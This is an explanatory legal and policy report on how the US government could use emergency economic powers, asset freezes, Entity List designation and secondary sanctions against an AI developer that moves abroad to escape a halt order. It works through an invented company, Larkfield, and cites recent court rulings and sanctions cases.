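# Sanctions and export blacklisting against an AI developer that moves abroad

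## What it means to sanction an AI developer that has moved abroad

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade, payments or property to change a target's behaviour without using force. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) lists frozen property, banned transactions and export controls as examples. The usual targets are foreign governments, weapons traders, drug traffickers and terrorist groups. An American AI developer that moved abroad would be an unusual target.

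A government can issue a halt order, a binding order to stop or limit the training or use of an AI system. At home it can enforce the order directly, because officials can go to court, inspect data centres and arrest managers who defy a judge. Those powers mostly end at the border, so a company that moves its legal seat, staff or computing to another country (a "departed developer") escapes much of their reach. The country that receives it, the host state, may have no law against the work and may not want to enforce another country's. The home state then has to look for economic pressure that works from abroad. It can target the company's money and supplies, as well as the firms that serve it, above all the host, the foreign company that provides its data centres or cloud computing.

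The United States has never sanctioned an AI developer for moving abroad. The closest case is the Chinese government's intervention against Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore. Any claim about sanctions on an American developer that leaves is therefore an inference, though the public US statutes and the many other companies that have been sanctioned provide substantial evidence for it.

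### Calls to leave in 2026

The idea that AI work might move to escape regulation predates 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning by OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing the country with the loosest rules, would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI was making a lobbying argument about the industry and did not announce any plan to move.

Calls for AI developers to move abroad became specific after a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 27 February 2026 the President told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, because it would not remove two limits on how its model could be used. A manifesto published the next day, *A Safe Harbour for Responsible AI* (2026), asked Europe to offer Anthropic a new home. More appeals followed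 in June, when a Commerce Department order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models. One was a petition, *Invite Anthropic to relocate legal headquarters to Europe*. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, an opinion piece that CounterPunch also ran, advised AI firms in general to move both their legal domicile and their operations abroad. It suggested they look for a government that would pledge non-interference in return for investment in infrastructure. All of these appeals came from outside the companies.

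In late June 2026 Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. He proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The letter did not specify whether this meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or a looser arrangement. Pröll conceded that people would doubt it could work. Virkkunen's office had given no public answer when the article appeared on 29 June, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic*.

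There are good reasons to doubt that such an offer could succeed soon. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a March 2026 essay, Anton Leicht argued that a leading developer depends mainly on computing capacity and capital markets, and that America's allies can match neither. Leicht compared the roughly one million Trainium2 chips that Amazon was bringing online for Anthropic with the approximately 57,000 AI chips in Europe's entire public supercomputing programme. Leicht also thought that loud public invitations would backfire. Washington knows that leaving is impractical, so an offer does not strengthen the company's bargaining position, and the company would have to reject it visibly to avoid retaliation.

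### What moves and what stays

Moving a company abroad can mean moving several things, and American law treats each of them differently. The closest existing analysis of the scenario is Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay by Anders Woodruff. It argues that a developer seeking full independence from Washington would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The legal seat and the management also belong on that list.

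The legal seat is the country under whose law the group's top company exists. Moving it is largely a matter of paperwork, tax and shareholder consent, and no machines have to move, but it changes how sanctions apply. American sanctions bind "US persons", who include companies organised under US law, US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and everyone physically in the United States. A new parent company organised abroad is not a US person, so it does not have the same duty to comply. However, it can be subjected to measures aimed at foreigners, including a Commerce Department blacklist that contains no US persons.

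American managers and staff who move abroad with the company are still US persons, with the same duties as a bank in New York, while their foreign colleagues have far fewer. A company can also employ staff abroad without relocating. Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its sixth European office in May 2026 and planned to triple its international workforce. It remained an American company.

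For computers, ownership matters as well as location. Redwood Research's essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* assumes that a departing developer would try to ship its chips out. It argues that the US government could stop this, since moving a controlled chip across the border counts as an export even when nobody sells it. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, it drew the objection that a developer need not own data centres, so it could move to Europe and keep renting American ones. It could, but it would still depend on firms that the US government can command. Leicht expected the government to cut off remote access quickly if it chose to.

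Renting computing power from an American cloud company's data centre outside the United States is a middle case. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres in other countries, suggests that jurisdiction over US operators may be America's second most far-reaching lever on AI development abroad, after export controls on chips. According to the review, Washington would probably have to negotiate claims of jurisdiction with the countries where the data centres are located. American sanctions bind a US company's foreign branches, but only some programmes, such as those on Iran and North Korea, also bind its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

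Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the easiest part of a developer to move abroad and probably the hardest to get back. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers, and a copy abroad keeps working whatever happens to the original. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that US export rules can cover software and data as well as goods, and that posting non-public data on the internet can count as an export. However, the rules may not restrict weights at any given time. Redwood Research treats taking the intellectual property abroad as illegal, while a commenter on LessWrong doubted that weights were controlled at all.

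Money, finally, is wherever the bank is. A deposit in California does not leave American reach because the depositor has a new address.

Redwood Research concludes that the executive branch could easily stop a leading developer from leaving, and probably would. The argument is strongest for a developer that leaves suddenly and completely, taking millions of chips with it. It is weaker for one that moves its headquarters first and its computing over several years, though Redwood expects a backlash there too. A developer that moves gradually also leaves more behind for its home state to put pressure on. Dan Toma (2026), commenting on the Austrian proposal in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, writes that moving a company does not necessarily move its dependencies.

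### The four tools

**Blocking** is the freezing of property. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, does this by designation, which means officially naming a person or company as a target and adding the name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List). Nobody may then transfer, withdraw or otherwise deal in the target's property without a licence if that property is in the United States or held by a US person. The legal basis is usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) states that an entity is also blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if the entity itself is not listed. Listing a parent company therefore also freezes the property of its majority-owned subsidiaries.

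**A payment cutoff** stops money from moving, whether or not there is a balance to freeze. Blocking a company has this effect, because a US bank that handles a payment in which the company has an interest must hold the funds. OFAC can also prohibit certain transactions without freezing anything, in which case the bank refuses them. Foreign banks are affected too, because they generally settle dollar payments through accounts they keep at US banks, known as correspondent accounts. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that a dollar transaction is a sufficient American link for US sanctions to apply, and that a foreigner who causes a US person to break them can be liable.

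**Entity List designation** is handled by a different department, Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company the items specified in its entry, often everything under the EAR, and the most common policy on applications is a presumption of denial. For an AI developer, the items that matter are chips. Officials can list a company that has broken no export rule if they find its activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Listing does not freeze the company's assets. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, American companies may still deal with a listed entity, with caution, and the export rules do not in themselves forbid bank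 transfers to it.

Through **secondary sanctions**, the United States penalises a foreign bank, cloud company or supplier for dealing with the target, even when the deal has no American element. OFAC may block the firm or, if it is a bank, cut it off from its correspondent accounts in the United States. These sanctions were once limited to a few programmes, notably the one on Iran, but OFAC says their explicit use is increasingly common. It also says most programmes have always allowed it to sanction foreigners who give "material support" to a sanctioned person. A foreign host or bank must therefore decide whether keeping one customer is worth risking its American business.

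A designation places immediate legal duties on everyone other than the listed company. A bank must freeze the company's account, for example, and a cloud provider must end its contract. The designation does not fine the company itself, but OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a firm that fails to comply, even if the firm did not know it was breaking the rules. OFAC gives the maximum penalty for each IEEPA violation as $377,700 as of January 2025, but the statute allows twice the value of the transaction if that is greater, as it would be for a large computing contract.

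To prosecute a developer, the Justice Department has to prove a crime in court, and in practice it needs the defendant within reach. Designation is an administrative act that requires neither a trial nor the target's presence, which is much of its appeal against a company that has already moved abroad.

OFAC states that blocked assets are frozen, "not seized", and that the owner keeps title to them. A bank moves blocked funds into a separate account that earns interest. The home state does not acquire the developer's chips or weights by blocking them, and the owner can use them again if the state removes the name from the list. OFAC gives a change in the behaviour that led to a listing as one ground for removal. A departed developer that agreed to obey the halt order would presumably seek removal on that ground.

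### An illustrative company

The effect of each tool depends on where a company's assets are, so this section uses an invented example with fixed figures. Larkfield is an AI developer founded in the United States that has moved abroad after a halt order. It spends $500 million a month.

| Part of the company | Where it is | Most direct American handle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | New parent company in host state H | Designation of the parent as a foreign company |
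| Staff | 1,500 people, of whom 900 are US persons | Ban on US persons working for a blocked employer |
| Rented chips | 70,000, from US-owned clouds | Blocking, which obliges US cloud companies to stop service |
| Other chips | 30,000, in a locally owned data centre in H | Entity List for replacements; secondary sanctions on the host |
| Cash in US banks | $5 billion | Blocking |
| Cash in foreign banks that depend on dollar clearing | $2 billion | Payment cutoff; secondary sanctions |
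| Cash in a local bank in H | $1 billion | Secondary sanctions, if the bank has anything to lose |

Larkfield has formally moved abroad, but 70 percent of its chips, 60 percent of its staff and five-eighths of its cash are still within fairly direct American reach. With no revenue, its $8 billion would last 16 months. Blocking the US accounts would leave $3 billion, enough for six months. If the banks that need dollar clearing also refused to pay out, Larkfield would have $1 billion, enough for two months. These estimates are rough, because customers might go on paying, a friendly investor or the host state might step in, and a company that has lost its rented chips no longer has to pay for them. The 30,000 chips in H would keep running for as long as the data centre's owner was willing to supply them with power.

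## When emergency economic powers reach a company that used to be American

Larkfield's bank in New York has no right to freeze the company's $5 billion at the government's request unless an official has the legal power to order the freeze. That power usually comes from the U.S. *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), or IEEPA.

The President may use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Most of the powers cover only property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", and only if the property, or the person dealing in it, is under US jurisdiction.

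An American company that has just moved its legal seat abroad meets the property condition almost automatically. Whether the threat now comes from abroad depends on how much of its work also moved. The President decides whether to declare an emergency, whatever the company does.

### Declaring the emergency

The President can declare an emergency without a vote in Congress. IEEPA requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", and to report at once on why the threat is extraordinary and why its source is foreign. Congress can end the emergency only by enacting a joint resolution, which in practice takes enough votes to override a veto. Emergencies therefore tend to last. *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, puts the average length at more than nine years and reports that more than half of the 69 emergencies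 that cited IEEPA were still in effect at the time of writing.

Judges have rarely blocked a President's declaration of an economic emergency. When President Reagan declared one over Nicaragua in 1985, a federal court held that it lacked the resources and expertise to decide whether Nicaragua was enough of a threat. Other courts have read the text of the Act as leaving that decision to the President. WilmerHale suggests that a challenge might have a better chance where the government relies on novel facts, as it would against an AI developer that fled a halt order. Even so, a court would probably accept a President's declaration that powerful AI built beyond American supervision was an emergency.

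The U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's IEEPA tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) but did not change this deference. The government had argued that no court could review the emergencies behind the tariffs. The justices ruled on what a declared emergency allows the President to do, not on whether these emergencies were real.

The Act does limit what a declaration can be used for. The President may act only against the declared threat, not "for any other purpose". A new threat needs a new declaration, so the President could not simply add Larkfield to the emergency over Iran. An order aimed at the dangers of Larkfield's AI system could fit the Act, but an order meant to punish the company for leaving, or to frighten others into staying, would be much harder to defend.

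Courts also review OFAC's choice of target more closely than the President's declaration of an emergency. They can set aside a designation as arbitrary, and WilmerHale expects the government to have difficulty defending one if nothing rational links the target to the declared emergency, or if officials treat similar organisations differently. If three foreign companies were training comparable systems and OFAC designated only the one that used to be American, that company would have a reasonable complaint unless officials could identify something that made it more dangerous.

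### Does the threat come from abroad?

IEEPA does not define the "source" of a threat or specify how large a "substantial part" must be. This hardly matters for most targets, such as an Iranian missile programme, because the threat clearly comes from abroad. But if the target is an AI developer that has left the United States, the main dispute could be whether enough of the threat has its source abroad.

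Larkfield would argue that any danger is American, because Americans founded the company and trained its models in the United States, and only its address has changed. It could also cite the halt order as evidence that officials saw the danger as domestic, since they had ordered the company to stop work in the United States.

The government would answer that the risk comes from what happens next. Managers in the host state now decide what to train, a halt order no longer binds them, and American inspectors cannot reach the 30,000 chips there. The phrase "substantial part" helps this argument because the government does not have to show that the whole threat is foreign. The case would get stronger with every month of new training in the host state. Presidents have also read the condition broadly. One of the emergencies behind the tariffs was the trade deficit, even though every import has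 an American buyer.

The government probably has the stronger argument if the company's computing and decision-making have really moved abroad. If they haven't, its argument is much weaker, and a court could rule against the President on the narrow ground that the emergency isn't foreign, without questioning whether it is serious.

### Property with a foreign interest

IEEPA does not define a "national" of a foreign country either, but lawyers ordinarily treat a company as a national of the country under whose law it exists. On that view, Larkfield's new parent company is a foreign national, so its deposits in New York, its shares in any remaining American subsidiary and its contracts with American cloud companies are all property in which a foreign national has an interest.

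Some IEEPA powers do not depend on a foreign interest. The President may regulate or prohibit "any transactions in foreign exchange" by anyone under US jurisdiction, as well as the import and export of currency and securities. A developer that needs to convert dollars into local currency to pay for a data centre could face these restrictions even if all its owners were American.

In cases about American charities, courts worked out how small a foreign interest in property can be and still bring it under IEEPA. OFAC designated the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity based in Texas, in 2001 for supporting Hamas, the Palestinian group that the United States lists as terrorist. The foundation argued that its money was outside IEEPA because Hamas had no legally enforceable claim on it. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in 2003. Congress had written "any interest"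 without setting a lower limit, and the court accepted Treasury's definition of the term as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The court also had evidence of what WilmerHale describes as ample financial ties and coordination between the foundation and Hamas.

A year earlier, the federal appeals court in Chicago had reached a similar result for the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The foundation, an American corporation, held legal title to the property, but the judges cared more about who could benefit from the assets and control their use. An Oregon charity, Al Haramain, later lost on similar grounds after the court found that it had operated much like a branch office of an international network.

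Under these rulings, the government can freeze a company's assets even if the company is incorporated in the United States. It is less clear how far the rulings apply to a company with ordinary commercial ties. The charities were designated because of their connections to foreign groups that the government already treated as terrorists. A developer's foreign connections might be a pension fund that owns shares, a landlord and customers who have paid in advance. If the definition means what it appears to mean, each of them has an interest "of any nature". But then nearly every large American company would meet the condition, and only the foreign threat requirement would keep the sanctions law from becoming a general power over American business.

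### Four hard cases

**Only the legal seat has moved.** Suppose Larkfield had created a parent company in the host state but kept its offices, staff and all 100,000 chips in the United States. The property condition would be met, but the threat would barely have a foreign source, since everything dangerous would still be happening in the United States. The government would have little need of IEEPA, because it could enforce the halt order directly against the people and the machines. Freezing the parent's property would only add pressure.

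**The company is abroad, but its founders and owners are all American.** The owners' nationality does not protect the company, because the developer is itself a foreign national with an interest in its own property, whoever holds the shares. American ownership matters more for the founders' personal assets. A founder's house in California is hard to bring within the property condition if no foreigner has any interest in it. But the founder, as a US person, may not deal with the blocked company.

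**The company is still at home but plans to leave.** Freezing all its property would be hard to justify, because it is not a foreign national and any foreign threat it poses lies in the future. The President could more easily block the steps it would take to leave. A lease from a foreign host, a transfer of assets to a new foreign parent and a payment to a bank in the host state all involve a foreign national's interest, and IEEPA lets the President "prevent or prohibit" such dealings. The President could also hold assets in place for a time by using a power Congress added in 2001 to block property during an investigation.

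The Institute for Law & AI considered something similar for overseeing AI in general, not for departing companies. It suggested that the government could build a partial licensing regime by making foreign transactions conditional on safety checks. For example, American developers might have to pass an evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers before selling in the United States. A developer with customers abroad could thus come under IEEPA before it moved anything. The Institute's major caveat was that the Act exempts "informational materials," and nobody knows whether model weights count.

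**The company has foreign investors and never moved.** The foreign interest is the only condition the government can readily meet. The investors' shares are plainly foreign property, and the government can cite the charity cases to argue that the foreign interest extends to the company's own assets. But the staff, the computers and the danger are all in the United States. Freezing the investors' shares would stop them from selling or collecting dividends, and would not stop a training run. Targeting the company itself would mean using a law about foreign threats to regulate a domestic industry, which is the kind of use the Supreme Court's tariff decision is most likely to undermine.

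### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose duties on imports from almost every trading partner. The Act allows the President to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating imports. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

All six justices in the majority agreed on a textual argument. IEEPA does not mention duties or tariffs, and Congress uses such words when it means to delegate the power to impose tariffs. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

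The six then divided over the major questions doctrine, which requires an executive official who claims an extraordinary power to have clear authorisation from Congress, not just an ambiguous phrase in an old statute. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, declined to use it because she thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that Congress had clearly authorised tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) points out that only the parts with majority support are binding precedent. The major questions reasoning lacked that support, so it is not binding.

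In the binding part of the opinion, Roberts wrote for the majority that each of the nine verbs in IEEPA, among them "block", "regulate", "nullify", "prevent" and "prohibit", allows a distinct action in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". His examples were a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. He distinguished tariffs from these actions because tariffs raise revenue. Kagan counted 99 possible actions by pairing the nine verbs with eleven kinds of dealing, such as "transfer", "use" and "importation". She wrote that, leaving aside the disputed power to "regulate" "importation", none of the other 98 raises money. Jackson concluded from the committee reports behind the Act that Congress had wanted the President to be able to freeze and control foreign property.

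A lawyer for the government would find all this reassuring. *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the decision leaves the authority to impose sanctions mostly untouched. The Act uses the word "block" only in connection with an investigation, but the power to "prohibit" any "transfer" or "withdrawal" can support a lasting freeze. Presidents have frozen foreign property under IEEPA for decades. If OFAC froze the New York account of Larkfield's foreign parent, the freeze would be unusual only because of who owned the account.

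The company's lawyers would start from Roberts's reasons for doubting the tariff power. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century, the claimed power had no limit on amount or duration, and the economic stakes were enormous. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may reshape delegated executive power well beyond trade, though the doctrine's future remains unsettled. The lawyers would argue that no President has used IEEPA to enforce a domestic halt order against an AI company founded in the United States. Congress passed the Act partly to rein in Presidents who had stretched an older emergency law, so it would be strange to read into it an unstated power to decide who may train an AI model.

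Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. He rejected an exemption for foreign affairs too, but on the narrower ground that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. He left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs", which may well include the power to freeze a foreign company's deposits. The government had credited its tariffs with trillions of dollars in deficit reduction. Larkfield's $8 billion is small by comparison, although a general power to halt AI companies would not be small.

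The votes favour the government in the central case. Only three justices applied the major questions doctrine to IEEPA. Kagan's group would ask what the text means in context, and the text plainly covers prohibiting transfers of foreign property. Kavanaugh's group read the President's powers even more broadly. A challenger needs five votes, so it would have to persuade at least two justices who did not rely on the doctrine in February. That looks difficult for a developer whose managers and computers are abroad.

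A legal challenge looks less difficult for a developer that never left, or one that moved only on paper. That developer could combine the novelty of the government's claim with a textual argument that the threat is not foreign, and Kagan's "modicum of common sense" about what Congress delegates might well help it. The legal basis for the halt order could matter too. If Congress had passed a law allowing the government to stop dangerous training, a freeze supporting that law would hardly look like a President inventing AI policy. If the halt order itself rested on a doubtful reading of an old statute, the freeze would be legally doubtful too.

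The Institute for Law & AI reached a compatible view before the tariff case. It listed IEEPA among the more promising existing authorities for overseeing advanced AI, but concluded that a comprehensive tracking and licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Freezing one foreign company's assets is a much narrower action than licensing an industry, and the tariff decision makes that difference more important.

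### Using powers that already exist

The government might prefer to fit the developer into an existing programme rather than declare a new emergency. The most obvious candidate is Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015 to declare an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. The Federal Register (2015) lists a presidential notice of 24 March 2026 in its entry for the order, which is consistent with the yearly renewal that such an emergency needs.

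OFAC can designate a company under the order only if it connects the company to cyber-enabled activity that originates or is directed from outside the United States and poses a significant threat to the country. The activity must also have a harmful purpose or effect that the order covers, such as damaging critical infrastructure, disrupting a computer network or stealing trade secrets for commercial gain. OFAC can also designate companies that support such activity.

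Since June 2025 the target must also be foreign. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Executive Order on Cyber Security* (2025) reports that the President narrowed the order to "any foreign person". The White House said it wanted to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents", according to A&O Shearman's *Trump White House Issues Executive Order on Cybersecurity*. An AI developer therefore has some protection from this order while it is American, and loses it if it moves its legal seat abroad.

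Larkfield still would not qualify merely by training a model. It has not broken into anyone's computer, and defying a halt order is not hacking. It would come closer to qualifying if it sold a system that customers used to attack American networks, or if it had obtained its technology through a computer intrusion. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on the weak argument that a model's ability to hack amounts to malicious activity even if nobody has yet misused it.

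There is a mild precedent for attaching AI rules to the cyber emergency. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied on it to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Under a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, the companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose training runs could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. A developer that had left the United States and rented American chips could have appeared in those reports. Because the proposal was about collecting information, it gives little support to freezing a customer's money.

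The other candidate is the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which applies to a foreign person who has knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of an American's trade secrets. The theft must have occurred on or after 5 January 2023, and must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The Act also covers foreigners who significantly supported the theft, companies that the thieves own or control, and the foreign chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

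Once the President identifies a foreign company in a report to Congress, the Act requires at least five of twelve possible sanctions, unless the President waives them in the national interest. The options include freezing the company's property, adding it to the Entity List, banning bank transfers and banning American investment. The President can use IEEPA's powers to carry out the Act, and nothing in it requires a new declaration of emergency. American founders are not "foreign persons", but one of the twelve options allows sanctions on a company's principal executive officers without specifying that they must be foreign.

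The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools called Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) traces the case to Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, who stole and sold eight components of cyber exploits meant only for the US government and selected allies. A court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The State Department then imposed five of the twelve sanctions on the two companies, and OFAC designated them under the cyber order the same day, so the government can use the two authorities together.

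When a developer moves abroad as a whole, there may be no theft for the government to act on. If Larkfield owns its model weights, sending them to its new parent is not theft, even if the transfer breaks export rules. The government would need another American victim, such as a partner whose confidential chip designs or software went abroad without permission.

The Act fits a breakaway company much better. Suppose Larkfield obeyed the halt order and stayed, but forty of its researchers copied the weights and started a new company in the host state. The weights would be secrets stolen from an American company, and the new company would be a foreign person that had benefited from the theft. The government would still have to show that the theft threatened national security or the economy, and it would have to act before the statute expires on 5 January 2030.

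## Asset freezes and payment cutoffs

An asset freeze works much the same way whichever statute authorizes it. The clearest recent example is the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people in The Hague for war crimes and other grave offences. On 9 October 2026 the State Department put the court itself on the SDN List, having already listed individual judges and prosecutors. Like a developer that has moved abroad, the court works from a friendly country and depends on American technology, though it is not a company. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American financial services, technology companies and the dollar, and gave Americans six months to end their dealings with it.

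### From the order to the frozen account

The process starts with an executive order that defines whom officials may list. President Trump signed the order behind the ICC sanctions in February 2025. According to *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the order covers foreigners who directly take part in the court's efforts to prosecute Americans or citizens of certain allies. It also covers foreigners who materially support those efforts or a blocked person, and anyone a blocked person owns or controls.

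An order about AI would need its own criteria, such as training a model above a certain size despite a halt order. The wording matters because officials can add names under it without going back to the President. The 2021 order on Russia covers directors and senior executives of blocked companies and their adult children, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described in *Vassiliades v. Blinken*. A similarly broad order could apply to Larkfield's foreign managers personally.

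OFAC then publishes the target's name, with details that help banks recognise it. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026) lists the court's president, Tomoko Akane, with a country and a date and place of birth. OFAC does not normally warn a target first, because the target could empty its accounts. The ICC had an unusually long warning of 20 months between the order and its own listing. Steptoe cites a Reuters report that court officials spent months replacing Microsoft software and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance. Larkfield would also prepare if it saw a designation coming, and its $5 billion in US banks would be easy to move.

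A US bank must freeze the target's money as soon as the listing takes effect, unless a licence postpones the duty. It must find every account and payment in which the target has an interest, and report what it holds to OFAC within ten business days. Chambers adds that the bank must report again every year by 30 September. If Larkfield owed the bank $200 million, the bank could not take the money from the frozen account, because the rules prohibit that kind of set-off. Steptoe notes that judgments and liens against blocked property are void without a licence, so other creditors could not collect from the account either.

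OFAC can soften a freeze by issuing licences. A general licence is published for anyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence goes to a named applicant. For example, OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1* lets an association of prosecutors carry out certain transactions until June 2027.

Many designations come with a general licence that allows a wind-down period for people to finish or unwind their dealings with the target. This period has usually been short for individuals. When OFAC listed Akane and a senior trial lawyer on 18 August 2026, *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed wind-down dealings until 17 September, and any payment to either of them had to go into a blocked account in the United States. *General License No. 11* had allowed 30 days for an earlier group.

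The court itself received a 180-day licence. Until 7 April 2027 it can pay salaries, rent and ordinary suppliers, even from its blocked accounts, and its member states can keep paying their contributions. The State Department has said it may adjust the licence depending on whether those states address American objections.

Larkfield could receive a similar licence that would lapse unless the company obeyed the halt order. But a training run might finish within 180 days. To stop the training, officials would have to leave computing out of the licence. Customers who relied on Larkfield's models would then lose service at once, unless the cloud companies could separate the chips that train models from those that serve customers.

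Banks and suppliers obey because of the penalties. Besides the civil fines, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Since 2024 the government has had ten years to bring a case, up from five. In May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian company, agreed to pay $275 million over 32 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions. Chambers reports that OFAC found Adani had ignored signs that gas it bought from a Dubai trader came from Iran.

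The developer still owns its blocked money, but the Justice Department can seek forfeiture of assets involved in a sanctions violation. If Larkfield tried to move money out through a front company, it could lose that money permanently.

### Subsidiaries, partners and front companies

OFAC counts indirect ownership when it applies the 50 percent rule to unlisted companies, and it adds together the stakes of different blocked persons. Suppose it blocks both Larkfield's parent company and a foreign investor who finances it. If the parent owns 30 percent of a data-centre venture and the investor owns 25 percent, the venture is blocked too, because together they own 55 percent. If OFAC blocks only the parent, the venture can keep using its own bank accounts, although the parent's 30 percent stake is frozen.

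The rule also applies through a chain of companies. If the parent owns 60 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 60 percent of a laboratory, the laboratory is blocked even though the parent's effective share is 36 percent.

The parent's obvious response would be to reduce its stake to 49 percent. The law firm Davis Polk describes OFAC guidance on "sham transactions", in which blocked persons use trusts or companies to hide a continuing interest in property. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead* gives an example from June 2022, when OFAC blocked a Delaware trust holding more than $1 billion. OFAC had concluded that the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov still had an interest in the trust behind complex legal structures and front persons. If Larkfield sold its laboratory to its former managers, officials would probably suspect that it had kept a hidden interest.

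### Why a payment between foreigners passes through the United States

Suppose Larkfield's bank in the host state sends $20 million to a supplier of cooling equipment in a third country. Both companies and both banks are foreign, but the payment is in dollars, so Larkfield's bank tells the US bank that holds its correspondent account to deduct $20 million. The supplier's bank receives the same amount in its own account at that US bank or another one.

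The payment passes briefly through a bank that must obey US sanctions. If the bank recognises Larkfield as the sender, it holds the $20 million in a blocked account in the United States, and the supplier is not paid. Human Rights Watch (2020) described this effect during an earlier round of ICC sanctions and noted that a payment can be blocked even if it passes through such a bank only momentarily.

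Some payments can avoid the United States. If Larkfield and the supplier both hold dollars at the same foreign bank, that bank can move the money between their accounts on its own books. Payments in euros or the host state's currency usually don't need an American bank either, so Larkfield could switch its contracts to those currencies if its suppliers agreed. Removing Larkfield's name from a dollar payment would be much riskier, because the bank that removed it could be liable for causing an American bank to break the law.

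### What the freeze would reach

The table shows Larkfield's position on the first day if everyone did exactly what the law required and OFAC granted no licence.

| Part of the company | What the law would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in US banks | All withdrawals and transfers | Nothing |
| $3 billion in foreign banks | Dollar payments that pass through US banks | The balances, and most payments in other currencies |
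| 70,000 chips rented from US-owned clouds | Service from any US company | Possibly, service from a cloud company's foreign subsidiary |
| 30,000 chips in host state H | Help from US persons | The chips' operation |
| 900 US-person staff | Their work and their pay | Nothing |
| 600 other staff | Salaries that pass through US banks | Their work |
| Customers | Sales to US persons | Sales to foreigners who can pay without using an American company |

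The cloud contracts fall under the freeze because OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". An American cloud company would have to cut off Larkfield's service, and it could return prepaid fees only into a blocked account. The freeze might not cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Steptoe reads the ICC order as not covering subsidiaries incorporated abroad, but warns them about rules against evasion and against Americans facilitating prohibited transactions. A local subsidiary would probably struggle to run thousands of chips for Larkfield without help from engineers at its American parent.

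American customers would have to stop paying for Larkfield's models and using its service, unless the Act's exemption for informational materials protected them. A business in Paris could lawfully keep its subscription and pay by bank transfer in euros. Consumers would have more trouble, since many pay with Visa or Mastercard or through an American app store.

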